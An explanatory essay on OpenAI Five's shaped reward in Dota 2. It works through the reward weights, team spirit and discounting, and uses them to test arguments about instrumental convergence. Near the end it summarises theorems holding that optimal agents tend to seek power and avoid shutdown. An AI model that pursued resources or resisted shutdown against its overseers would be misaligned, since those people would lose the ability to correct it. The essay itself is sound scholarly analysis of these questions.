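# OpenAI Five's Shaped Reward for Gold, Experience and Last Hits in Dota 2

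## Dota 2, OpenAI Five and the question in dispute

OpenAI Five was a team of five neural networks that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence company, trained it from June 2018 to April 2019. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, becoming the first AI system to defeat the world champions of an esport. The networks learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favour the actions that earned more. OpenAI used a shaped reward, which combined a reward for winning with rewards for intermediate results, including gold, experience and the destruction of buildings. A win-only reward, the obvious choice for a game, depends only on the result.

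The choice of reward bears on a dispute about advanced AI that began roughly a decade before the match. Some writers expect capable agents to seek resources and control regardless of their goals, because both help with almost any goal. Others think this expectation projects human ambition onto machines. OpenAI Five gathered gold, held territory and traded one for the other well enough to beat the best human players, so it looks like evidence for the first view. The strength of that evidence depends on the rules of Dota 2 and on which decisions the networks made themselves.

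### The game

Two teams, the Radiant and the Dire, defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each team has five players, and each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Players pick their heroes before the game begins, from a pool that numbered 117 at the time of OpenAI Five. Each base contains a large building called the ancient. The game ends when one ancient is destroyed, typically after about 45 minutes. Nothing else counts towards the result, so a team can lose despite having more kills and more gold than its opponents.

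Three paths called lanes connect the bases. At regular intervals, each base sends a group of creeps down every lane. Creeps are small computer-controlled soldiers that walk towards the enemy base and attack any enemies they meet. Towers guard each lane, and attackers have to destroy them in order, starting with the outermost. Each lane also has barracks behind its innermost tower, and a team that destroys the enemy's barracks gets stronger creeps in that lane.

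Heroes begin weak, and players spend much of the game making them stronger. When a creep dies, nearby heroes on the opposing team gain experience, and the player who struck the killing blow, called the last hit, also gets gold. Experience raises a hero's level and improves its abilities. Gold buys items, which make the hero hit harder, survive longer or do something new. Farming means killing creeps for gold and experience, either in the lanes or in the forest between them. Killing enemy heroes and towers also earns gold. A hero's gold plus the value of its items is its net worth, the usual rough measure of who is ahead. A hero that dies is out of play for a while, but its player can spend gold on a buyback, which returns it at once.

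The map does not have enough gold for every hero, so human teams give most of the farm to two or three heroes, the cores, who gain most from expensive items. The others, the supports, get little gold. They protect the cores and buy shared items such as wards, which reveal a small area of the map. A core often farms in the safe lane, where the two sides' creeps meet closer to the core's own tower. This is the bottom lane for the Radiant and the top lane for the Dire.

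Each team sees only the area around its own units and buildings. Fog of war hides the rest of the map, so the team has to guess what the enemy is doing there. Players say a team has map control when it can move freely through a region that is dangerous for its opponents to enter. Map control makes farming safer and gives the team a better chance at the enemy's towers, but the game doesn't count it as it counts gold. The area around Roshan, a powerful creature hostile to both teams, matters more than most. The team that kills him receives the Aegis, an item that revives its holder after one death, and teams like to have it before they attack a base.

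For a human player, then, gold, experience, ground and the Aegis are all means. Nobody wins by owning them.

### How OpenAI built the player

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the system. The "five networks" were copies of one network with about 159 million parameters. Each copy controlled one hero and had its own memory. It also received an input identifying its hero, which allowed the copies to act differently. The copies had no separate channel for communicating with one another. Every fourth frame, each copy read about 16,000 numbers, such as positions, health, gold and the state of buildings, and selected an action. A typical game involved about 20,000 decisions per hero, whereas a chess game usually lasts about 80 moves.

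The network started with random parameters and learned by self-play, with no recordings of human games to copy. It played 80% of its games against itself and 20% against older versions, so that it would not lose the ability to beat earlier strategies. In its first public account of the system, OpenAI (2018) reported that the heroes walked aimlessly around the map in the earliest games, and that after several hours of training they had begun to farm and fight over the middle lane.

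OpenAI Five was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). After each stretch of play, PPO compares the reward that followed an action with the reward the network had predicted, and makes the action more likely if the outcome was better and less likely if it was worse. It also limits how far each update can move the network from the version that played the games, which keeps learning stable.

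By the time of the OG match, OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself over ten months. During that time Valve kept changing the game, and the researchers enlarged the network, gave it new inputs and carried it over from one version to the next more than twenty times. The system played only a part of Dota 2. The final pool had 17 heroes; the researchers had trained with up to 25, but the newer ones were not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match. They also removed a few items that let a player control several units at once.

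Hand-written scripts, rather than the network, made some decisions. One script bought items. It kept each hero supplied with consumables such as healing until a certain time in the game, and bought everything else in a set order for that hero. Other scripts set the order in which abilities improved, chose which items a hero carried ready for use, and controlled the courier, a unit that brings purchases from the shop to the heroes. During training, the item script randomly varied the order of purchases, adding items according to how often people buy them for that hero. Berner and colleagues say this was the only part of the system that relied on data from human games.

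The network never chose which items to buy, but from December 2018 it decided whether to spend gold on a buyback, which a script had decided until then. A script also used the network's forecast of each hero's final net worth to decide which hero should buy the wards.

The scripted item purchases affect how OpenAI Five's farming should be interpreted. A person who farms for a particular item plans to buy it and use it to win a fight. In OpenAI Five, a script handled the purchase. The network's inputs included its current gold and the next item due, so it could in principle have learned to time its fights around a purchase. But it did not need to, since more gold tended to be followed by a stronger hero, partly because programmers had chosen sensible purchases in advance.

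### Where would a drive for resources come from?

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, stated the sceptical view in 2018 in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He wrote that the fear that a clever machine will want to take over confuses intelligence with motivation. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal comes from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Pinker attributes the human tendency to want power and property to natural selection, a competitive process that bundled our reasoning with goals such as "dominating rivals and amassing resources". A system that people design need not have those goals. He repeated the argument almost word for word in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*.

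Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave a more biological version of the argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, five months after the OG match. They wrote that intelligence does not generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do", since both are adaptations that an animal may use for many ends. They pointed out that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight for access to mates. Orangutans show a similar difference between the sexes. LeCun and Zador concluded that the search for dominance goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. They argued that AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and that their intelligence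 can serve whatever goals people set.

The opposing view goes back to the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, including drives to protect themselves, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently. By a drive he meant a tendency "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a lecture he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot that would try to steal resources. Its only goal would be to play good chess, but more computing power would help it play better.

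Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, generalized this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some intermediate goals raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this instrumental convergence, and his examples were survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to file their tax returns, though nearly all of them have reasons to do it.

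Bostrom and Pinker agree that intelligence does not by itself bring a desire for conquest. Bostrom opens his paper with a warning against anthropomorphism, and he too holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so an artificial mind might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. They disagree about what follows. Bostrom thinks that such a mind would still have reason to gather resources, since they would help it count. His argument does not depend on evolution, so showing that human greed is an evolved trait does not weaken it.

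Pinker does have a reply, though it is a different one. He considers the machine that turns the world into paper clips because someone told it to make paper clips, and he calls the story self-refuting. Its inventors would have to be brilliant enough to build such a machine and foolish enough to hand it control untested. The machine would have to be brilliant and yet unable to balance one goal against others, which for Pinker is part of what intelligence is. This is an argument that competent designers and competent machines would keep acquisition within bounds. It leaves standing the claim that resources are useful for most goals, and that claim is the one that a game can put to some sort of test. (Whether it holds in general is a matter for theory. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, put Bostrom's thesis through decision theory and found support for parts of it.)

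Dota 2 fits one of Bostrom's conditions well. He allows that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't easily turn them into something useful, and in Dota 2 the shop instantly turns gold into items. But Bostrom wrote mainly about superintelligent agents that work out by reasoning what would serve their goals, whereas OpenAI Five got its habits from millions of small corrections. An agent trained that way can learn to do something useful without representing it as useful.

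OpenAI Five is also a difficult case for the sceptics. Pinker traces greed to a competitive process, and self-play is competitive, since each version of the network improved by learning to beat recent versions. Self-play only partly resembles natural selection, because it involves no reproduction or struggle to survive. Still, "designed rather than evolved" poorly describes a player that began with random parameters and learned through 45,000 years of self-play.

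### Emergent and rewarded acquisition

Rewarded acquisition is gaining resources that a term of the reward function directly rewards. For example, when one of OpenAI Five's heroes takes a last hit and collects the gold, the acquisition is rewarded because the shaped reward included a term for gold gained. Emergent acquisition is gaining resources or control that no term directly rewards, because they help achieve something that is rewarded. The best-known candidate in OpenAI Five's play is control of lanes, which had no term in the reward. OpenAI observed in 2018 that the system repeatedly gave up its own safe lane in exchange for control of the enemy's, which forced the fighting onto ground that the opponents found harder to defend.

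Even that example is flawed, because the enemy's safe lane contains towers and OpenAI Five was rewarded for destroying them. It may have sought control of the lane only as the quickest way to its next reward. Control would still have been a means to something else, but not necessarily to winning.

OpenAI Five's gold collection cannot show whether instrumental convergence is true, because we would expect it either way. If the thesis is right, and a strong Dota player trained only to win would learn to farm, then OpenAI Five should farm. If agents instead gather only what they are rewarded for gathering, OpenAI Five should still farm, because it was rewarded for gold. Berner and colleagues call the system's style of play hard to analyse rigorously and "likely influenced by our shaped reward function".

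The team designed the reward function at the start of the project, based on its members' familiarity with Dota, and chose to reward things that players generally agree are good. Players agree that gold is good because it helps to win. The designers had thus already reasoned that gold is a means to winning, and they made acquiring it a goal for the network. In Pinker's terms, they bundled skill with the pursuit of resources, as natural selection did in human beings.

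## What the reward paid for, item by item

A hero in Dota 2 makes thousands of decisions before its team wins or loses, and the learning algorithm has to work out which of them mattered. Berner and colleagues give this difficulty, called the credit assignment problem, as their reason for using a shaped reward, which arrives soon after the decisions that earned it. Their published list has 21 entries. A Solo entry applies only to the hero that caused the event, while a Team entry applies in full to each of the five heroes.

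The difference between Solo and Team became large late in training, when the heroes shared all their rewards equally (a team spirit of 1). One unit of gold then added only 0.006 ÷ 5 = 0.0012 to each hero's reward, while an outer tower added its full 2.25. The tower was worth 2.25 ÷ 0.0012 = 1,875 gold. The last column below converts every entry this way.

| Event | Weight | Goes to | Equivalent in gold at team spirit 1 |
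|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team | 4,167 at minute 0, more later |
| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | Solo | 1 |
| Experience gained, per unit | 0.002 | Solo | 0.33 |
| Gold spent on items without the courier, per unit | 0.0006 | Solo | 0.1 |
| Last hit | −0.16 | Solo | −27 |
| Deny (killing one's own side's creep) | 0.15 | Solo | 25 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo | −100 |
| Dying | −1 | Solo | −167 |
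| Death of the courier | −2 | Team | −1,667 |
| Change in health, from empty to full | 2 | Solo | 333 |
| Change in mana, from empty to full | 0.75 | Solo | 125 |
| Gaining the Aegis | 5 | Team | 4,167 |
| Tier 1 (outermost) tower | 2.25 | Team | 1,875 |
| Tier 2 tower | 3 | Team | 2,500 |
| Tier 3 tower | 4.5 | Team | 3,750 |
| Tier 4 tower, beside the ancient | 2.25 | Team | 1,875 |
| Shrine | 2.25 | Team | 1,875 |
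| Barracks | 6 | Team | 5,000 |
| Unlocking mega creeps | 4 | Team | 3,333 |
| Damage to the ancient, from full health to none | 5 | Team | 4,167 |
| Being in the wrong lane, per second | −0.15 | Solo | −25 |

Mana is the energy that heroes spend on abilities. Mega creeps are the much stronger creeps that a team receives after destroying all the enemy's barracks. A shrine is a building that heals nearby allies.

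A team earns two-thirds of the reward for an enemy building as the building loses health, and the last third when it is destroyed. A team that takes half the health off an outer tower and then retreats still earns 0.75 for each hero, equivalent to 625 gold across the five heroes.

The payment for health follows a curve. A hero with a fraction x of its maximum health has the score

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) ÷ 2

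and the reward is twice the change in that score. Falling from full health to half costs 0.56, or about 94 gold. Falling from half to nothing costs 1.44, or about 240 gold. The team set this curve once and never tuned it.

Unlike the rewards for health and mana, the reward for gold is permanent. A hero that casts a spell loses the reward for the mana it uses and earns it back as the mana returns, but it keeps the reward for gold after spending the gold or losing it by dying. The amount of gold it holds therefore doesn't affect its reward. The only reward connected with spending is a small one for buying items without the courier, at a tenth of the rate for earning gold. A script chose the items, but the network had a purchase action when a hero stood near a shop, and this reward probably encouraged it to shop in person.

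The penalty for being in the wrong lane is the only entry based on a hero's position. A minute in the wrong lane subtracts 9 from the reward, as much as nine deaths. OpenAI added the penalty because the heroes had started moving down one lane as a group of five and fighting whatever they met, which brought quick rewards but left the gold and experience in the other lanes uncollected. At the start of each training game, OpenAI assigned every hero at random to some of the lanes and penalized it for leaving them. OpenAI explained in 2018 that this stopped at a random point in the game. The penalty taught heroes to spread out but did not reward them for controlling the lane they were in.

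### The negative weights for last hits and kills

OpenAI Five's published reward list gives last hits and kills negative weights. Berner and colleagues explain that the gold and experience from a kill already bring so much reward that they subtracted some to lower the total.

The negative weight makes sense for hero kills. The −0.6 cancels the first 100 gold of the bounty, but the killer's team also gains from the victim's loss, because each hero's reward falls by the average reward of its enemies. The victim's −1 for dying lowers its team's average by 0.2, which adds 0.2 to each of the five opponents, or 1 in all. A kill therefore earns the killer's team a net 0.4, before counting any gold, experience or damage.

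Last hits are harder to reconcile. Suppose a creep brings 40 gold and 57 experience to a hero standing alone, which is roughly what a melee creep gave in early 2019. The reward is

40 × 0.006 + 57 × 0.002 − 0.16 = 0.24 + 0.114 − 0.16 = 0.194.

Berner and colleagues put the total at about 0.4, twice what a 40-gold bounty gives. If anything, 40 gold is too high. In version 7.20, a player who denied a melee creep received 20% of its bounty, or 7 to 8 gold, according to Esports Tales' *Dota 2 7.20 update*, so the full bounty was about 35 to 40 gold. Patch 7.21 lowered the average by 3 gold, according to Valve's *Product Update* (2019). With a bounty of 32 to 37 gold, the total is 0.15 to 0.18. The bounty would have to be about 74 gold for the total to reach 0.4.

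An older version of the list offers a possible explanation. *Open AI 5*, a student report by Kollortz from Heidelberg University, reproduces weights from June 2018 and cites a file under the username "dfarhi", presumably David Farhi of the OpenAI team. In that version, the weight for a last hit is +0.16. With the plus sign, a creep worth 40 gold gives 0.24 for the gold and 0.16 for the last hit. The sum is 0.40, which matches the published total if experience is left out. There is good reason to leave it out, since the last hit itself brings only the gold.

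Kollortz's plus sign on last hits may not be a simple sign error, because the report keeps the minus signs on kills and deaths. *Open AI Five* (Kollortz, 2019), a set of slides on the same subject, also keeps them and gives +0.16 for last hits. The rest of the report's list closely matches the published one. Its figures for towers, shrines and barracks are each exactly a third of the published total because they cover only the reward for the final destruction. Its 2.5 for destroying the ancient and 2.5 for winning add up to the published 5.

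However, Berner and colleagues also explain the minus sign in words. luafun, an independent reimplementation of their reward, uses −0.16 too, but its programmer copied the published list, so this is not separate evidence. OpenAI may have reversed the sign after June 2018 and left an out-of-date total in the description. Or the published minus may be a mistake, with an explanation borrowed from the entry for hero kills. The 0.4 figure fits the second possibility better, but the documents are not enough to decide between them.

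The sign of the last-hit weight makes a large difference when a hero near a dying creep chooses whether to strike the last blow or leave it to its own creeps. With the published weights, a last hit with a bounty of 32 to 37 gold adds only 0.03 to 0.06 to the reward, equivalent to 5 to 10 gold. With a plus sign, the same last hit adds 0.35 to 0.38. Under the published weights, a last hit worth less than 27 gold would reduce the hero's reward. The sign doesn't affect the reward for gold from other sources, which is 0.006 per unit in both lists.

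Denying a creep earned more than that minimal figure for a last hit. The hero received 0.15 for the deny and 0.04 for its fifth of the bounty. NAVI's *Patch 7.21c focused on small balance changes* reported that the patch raised the opponents' share of a denied creep's experience from 30% to 35%. For a creep worth 57 experience, they therefore missed about 37, which was worth 0.07 to the denying team. The total was about 0.26, not counting any gold the enemy would have earned from the creep.

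The June 2018 list also gives 0.2 for a deny, where the published list gives 0.15. It has no reward for the Aegis, probably because OpenAI had not yet added Roshan to the game it was training on. It also omits the lane penalty, which OpenAI described that same month, so the list was incomplete. OpenAI's description at the time mentioned assists (helping to kill a hero), but neither list has a separate entry for them, so an assist earned reward only through the gold and experience it brought.

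A list of weights doesn't guarantee that the program worked as its designers intended. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the version that beat amateur teams did so despite a bug that gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25. The bug gave the system a strong incentive to stay at level 24.

### How OpenAI adjusted the raw reward

The network did not learn from the raw weights. OpenAI made three changes to each reward, and the learning algorithm then discounted rewards that lay in the future. Together the three changes give hero i, at minute T of the game, the reward

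r = w(T) × [(1 − τ) × ρᵢ + τ × ρ̄ − ρ̄ₑ]

where ρᵢ is the hero's own raw reward, ρ̄ is its team's average, ρ̄ₑ is the enemy team's average, τ is team spirit and w(T) is a weight that shrinks as the game goes on. For the win itself, w(T) is always 1.

**Subtracting the enemy's average.** Dota 2 has one winner, so Berner and colleagues made the rewards sum to zero. In 2018, OpenAI gave a more practical reason, which was to stop the agents from finding situations that benefited both sides. Suppose both teams farmed peacefully and collected 1,000 gold each. Without the subtraction, both would be rewarded, and two copies of the same network could learn to leave each other alone. The subtraction cancels those rewards, so a team is rewarded only for collecting more than its opponents.

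For the team, therefore, denying the enemy one gold was worth as much as gaining one. A unit gained raised the team's average reward by 0.0012, and a unit denied kept the enemy's average lower by the same amount. Early in training, when each hero still received most of its own reward, gaining gold was worth more to a hero than denying it to the enemy. At a team spirit of 0.3, a unit of its own gold was worth 0.0046 to a hero, nearly four times the 0.0012 for a unit denied to the enemy.

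The subtraction also doubled the difference in reward between winning and losing, from 5 to 10, because each winner received 5 and each loser received −5.

**Team spirit.** At a team spirit of 0, each hero receives only its own reward, and at 1 all five receive the average of their rewards. Berner and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1 during training, because a hero learns the basics of fighting faster when its reward depends on its own actions. OpenAI's 2018 post gives a range of 0 to 1 and the slides by Kollortz give 0.2 to 0.97, but these may describe different training runs.

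The change altered what a hero gained from its own farming:

| Team spirit | Value to a hero of 1 gold it collects | Value to it of 1 gold a teammate collects | Own gold equal to an outer tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0060 | 0 | 375 |
| 0.3 | 0.0046 | 0.0004 | 493 |
| 0.8 | 0.0022 | 0.0010 | 1,042 |
| 1 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 1,875 |

A tower gives each hero 2.25 at every team spirit setting, but a hero keeps less of the reward for its own gold as team spirit rises. So besides making the heroes cooperate, raising team spirit made every tower, barracks and Aegis five times as valuable relative to the gold a hero could have collected instead. The Aegis went from being worth 833 gold to 4,167.

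**Time weighting.** A hero that struggles to kill one creep at the start may kill a whole group with one blow at the end, so most of the raw reward comes late, and a network trained on it would neglect the early game. Berner and colleagues therefore multiplied every reward except the win by

w(T) = 0.6^(T ÷ 10 minutes).

The weight is 0.6 at minute 10, 0.36 at minute 20 and 0.22 at minute 30. The rewards for gold and towers shrink together, so their relative value stays the same. The reward for winning does not shrink, so it becomes more valuable relative to gold. If the game were about to be decided, the difference between winning and losing would equal about 8,300 gold at the start, 13,900 at minute 10 and 38,600 at minute 30.

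Even so, the intermediate rewards could exceed the reward for winning. If a team builds a lead of 10,000 gold at a steady rate over the first 30 minutes, each hero receives about 6.1 for it before discounting, more than the 5 for the win. To win, a team also has to destroy at least the three towers of one lane, the two beside the ancient and the ancient itself. Their raw weights total 19.25, nearly four times the reward for winning, though time weighting would cut this to about 4.2 if they all fell at minute 30.

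**Discounting.** A reinforcement learner usually values a reward less the further away it is. At each step, it multiplies future rewards by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. Berner and colleagues express this as a horizon,

H = seconds per step ÷ (1 − γ),

where a step is 0.133 seconds, and they raised H from 60 seconds to 840 during training. A reward t seconds away counts for about e^(−t ÷ H) of its full value. At a horizon of 840 seconds, a reward loses half its value in 9.7 minutes. At 60 seconds, it loses half in 42 seconds.

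In a game that will end at minute 30, raising its chance of winning by ten percentage points at minute 10 earns a team the same reward as collecting about 330 gold at once, the bounty of nine or ten melee creeps. The difference in reward between winning and losing is 10, so ten percentage points are worth 1. Discounting over the remaining 1,200 seconds reduces that to e^(−1200 ÷ 840) = 0.24. One unit of gold at minute 10 is worth 0.0012 × 0.6 = 0.00072 to each hero, and 0.24 ÷ 0.00072 is about 330.

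The result depends heavily on the horizon:

| Horizon | γ | Share of its value that a reward 20 minutes away keeps | Ten points of win probability, in gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | about 2 billionths | practically 0 |
| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | 0.0013 | 2 |
| 360 seconds | 0.9996 | 0.036 | 50 |
| 840 seconds | 0.9998 | 0.24 | 330 |

All four rows use a team spirit of 1 and count only the entry for winning. The winning side also collects the reward for the ancient's health, which raises the last figure to about 400.

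For most of the game, a distant victory had only a weak direct influence on the network, even at the longest horizon. The network had to learn to win mostly from nearer rewards, such as those for towers it could destroy in the next few minutes. Very strong play did not require a long horizon. OpenAI later trained a second network, Rerun, from scratch with a horizon that never exceeded 360 seconds, and it won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

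At the start of a game with a horizon of 840 seconds, time weighting and discounting together also cut the value of gold collected ten minutes later to 29% of the value of gold collected immediately. Giving up 100 gold was worthwhile only if it brought in at least 340 gold ten minutes later, so an investment in faster farming had to return its gold quickly.

While debugging, a member of the OpenAI Five team found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero improved it. The altered version won about 55% of its games against the original, but its shaped reward stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues believe this is why training had not found the improvement.

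### What had a payment and what did not

The weights and the adjustments together determine which of OpenAI Five's habits count as rewarded acquisition and which could be emergent.

| Behaviour | Direct payment | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting gold and experience | Yes | Any source, at the moment of gain |
| Denying creeps | Yes | 0.15, plus gold and the enemy's lost experience |
| Damaging and destroying buildings | Yes | Two-thirds of it for damage alone |
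| Taking the Aegis | Yes | 5 for each hero; nothing for using it well |
| Keeping health and mana high | Yes | Lost again when they fall |
| Keeping the enemy poor | Yes | Through the subtraction of the enemy's average |
| Holding gold in reserve | No | Gold pays once, when the hero collects it |
| Owning good items | No | A small payment for buying them in person |
| Giving the gold to a particular hero | No, at team spirit 1 | All five heroes share every unit equally |
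| Buying back a dead hero | No | The gold spent costs no reward |
| Placing wards and seeing the enemy | No | Only through what the team does with the information |
| Holding ground | No | Only through gold, buildings and the enemy's losses |

Of these, the division of gold among the heroes is the clearest test. With equal sharing, the reward for a last hit was the same whichever hero took it, so immediate reward alone gave the network no reason to prefer one hero to another. A preference could come from the gold's later effects, for example if it made one hero more dangerous than another. It could also be left over from early training, when each hero received most of its own reward, but such habits had time to fade. Berner and colleagues mention that team spirit had already reached 1 when they added an item called Divine Rapier on 28 November 2018, four and a half months before the match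 against OG.

Saving gold for a buyback is another behavior the network may have learned without direct reward. A hero gets no reward for saving gold and no penalty for spending it. If the network learned to keep enough gold for a buyback late in the game, or to decide when to buy back, it learned this from the benefit of returning to the fight. It had limited opportunity to learn either, because the item script spent the same gold and the network controlled buybacks only in the last months of training.

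The network also chose where to place wards, but it received no reward for placing them or for what they revealed. A well-placed ward could increase the reward only later, by helping the team avoid an ambush or catch an enemy alone.

The reward indirectly gave teams immediate credit for some of the value of map control, long before that control could help to win the game. No entry rewarded a team for occupying a region, and the lane penalty only discouraged heroes from leaving their randomly assigned lanes. But a team that drives its opponents out of their own forest and lanes prevents them from collecting gold, and the subtraction of the opponents' reward rewarded that at the full rate. If OpenAI Five kept its opponents from collecting 1,000 gold from creeps early in the game, each of its heroes would gain 1.2, as much as if the team had collected the gold itself.

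## What theory predicts when gold is paid for and when it is not

A reward for gold gives a learning program a sign of progress long before the game is won. It can also change which strategy collects the most reward, because a team that could win now may get more by farming first. Computer scientists have known since the 1990s which kinds of added reward avoid this risk, and OpenAI Five's reward for gold is not one of them.

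### Rewards that leave the best policy alone

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation, or state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, looked for extra rewards that a designer can add to a task without changing its best policy. The designer first gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

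γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping.

Along any path, all but two terms of the extra rewards cancel. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step, discounted once, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and its last term cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first step. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), since every path begins at s₀. If the potential is zero when the game ends, the other term is zero. Every policy then collects the same extra total, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy does not change.

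In an example game of three steps with γ = 0.9, the potential is the gold earned so far. An agent collects 10 gold on the first step, 10 on the second and none on the third, when the game ends and the potential drops to zero. The table compares potential-based shaping with a plain reward of 1 per unit of gold.

| Step | Gold earned so far | Potential-based reward | After discounting | Plain reward | After discounting |
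|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 → 20 | 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 | 7.2 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 20 → game over | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −16.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0 | | 19 |

An agent that never collects the gold gets 0 under either rule. With potential-based shaping, the collector's rewards also add up to 0, although it had early rewards of 9 and 8 to learn from. With the plain reward, the collector's total is 19, and an agent might give up some chance of winning to get it.

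*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that an added reward that is not potential-based may change the best policy, unless the designer knows something more about the task. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is harmless. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that were not potential-based. For example, an agent that earns a point for every step towards its goal, and loses nothing for stepping back, can earn points forever by walking back and forth. In 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* extended the theorem to the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

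### Why the reward for gold is different

Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping but warn that "the guarantees therein do not apply here". They don't explain why, but for gold the reason can be shown in one line of algebra.

Let G be the gold earned so far, G′ the same total one step later, and w the weight for gold. OpenAI Five's reward for the step was w(G′ − G). With wG as the potential, the safe reward would have been γwG′ − wG. The actual reward is therefore

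w(G′ − G) = [γwG′ − wG] + (1 − γ)wG′.

The bracketed part of the reward is potential-based, and therefore safe. The last term rewards the agent on every step for all the gold earned so far, even when no new gold comes in. OpenAI's program did not give this reward separately. It is the amount by which the actual reward exceeded the safe one.

The size of the standing payment depends on the horizon. Each team's reward counted against the other's, so once the heroes share their rewards equally, G is best read as a team's lead in gold earned. Each minute, the standing payment is 60 ÷ H of the lead's value, where H is the horizon in seconds. At 840 seconds that is 7.1%, so a lead of 10,000 gold was worth as much each minute as 714 new gold, and a deficit of 10,000 reduced the reward by the same amount. At 180 seconds it is a third of the lead. These figures leave out time weighting.

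The bracket, too, is harmless only if the last step takes back the whole potential, as the −20 does in the example. OpenAI Five's reward never took anything back, even when the game ended. In the three-step game, 4.42 of the collector's advantage of 19 comes from standing payments and 14.58 from the balance that was never taken back. With a horizon of 840 seconds, a unit of gold collected 20 minutes before the end gets 76% of its reward from the standing payment and 24% from the balance. A longer horizon shifts reward from the standing payment to the balance, but the two always add up to the full weight, so no choice of horizon would have made the reward safe.

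The reward for health came much closer to the safe form. A hero that took damage lost the reward it had gained by healing, so it could not keep accumulating reward this way. A hero that stayed at full health received a reward of about 0.14 a minute, compared with 0.86 for each hero on a team that held a 10,000 gold lead.

Time weighting, which multiplies the rewards for gold by 0.6 every ten minutes, changes the amounts but doesn't solve the problem. The potential can include the weight because the network observes how long the game has lasted. The standing payment then has to cover the falling weight as well as the discount, so it rises from 7.1% to 12.3% of the lead's current value per minute, although that value keeps shrinking. Without time weighting, a team that ended the game 10,000 gold ahead would keep a balance of 12 per hero, more than twice the reward of 5 for winning. With time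 weighting, the balance would be 2.6 if the game ended at minute 30.

Time weighting matters most for a team that has practically won. Suppose that at minute 30 a team can either finish the game or farm for five more minutes and be just as certain to win. With a horizon of 840 seconds, waiting reduces the value of the win from 5 to 3.5. Counting only gold and the win, the team would have to add about 1,500 gold to its lead in those five minutes to make up the difference if gold kept its full weight, and about 7,700 with time weighting. Time weighting therefore removed most of the incentive to drag out a won game.

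Earlier in the game, the reward greatly overvalued gold relative to how much it helped a team win. At minute 10 of a 30-minute game, 330 gold earned the same reward as a ten-percentage-point increase in win probability. If 330 gold improved a team's chances that much, a lead of 1,650 would turn an even game into a certain win, but Dota teams regularly come back from larger deficits. This does not prove that OpenAI Five farmed too much, because the reward overvalued towers and barracks in the same way, and farming takes time that a team could spend on them. The theorem also concerns a single agent that plays perfectly and sees the whole state of the game, whereas OpenAI Five had opponents, made mistakes and played under fog of war. The algebra does show that OpenAI Five could earn reward from gold that did nothing for its chances of winning.

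### What the theorems imply for a win-only reward

If the reward is only for winning, a perfect player would collect gold only because gold helps it win, as it does in Dota. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is much broader than this claim about gold, and several authors have tried to prove something like it.

The best-known attempt is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cite LeCun and Zador's article among those that attribute the worry about power-seeking to anthropomorphism, and reply that the tendency comes from the structure of the environment. In a simple example, one door leads to outcome A, and another leads to a room where the agent can choose between B and C. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes. In four of them the best outcome is behind the second door, so even an agent with no instincts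 would usually do better to take that door.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well the best policy does from that state, averaged across many possible rewards. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Their theorems generalize the counting in the example. When the options behind one action include a copy of the options behind another, the first action is best for at least as many rearrangements of any given reward as the second. In Pac-Man, death is a dead end, so staying alive is best under most rewards, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

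In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli strengthened the result. They showed that avoiding shutdown is best for at least three-quarters of the rearrangements in the earlier paper's main example, raising the previous minimum of half. They add that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

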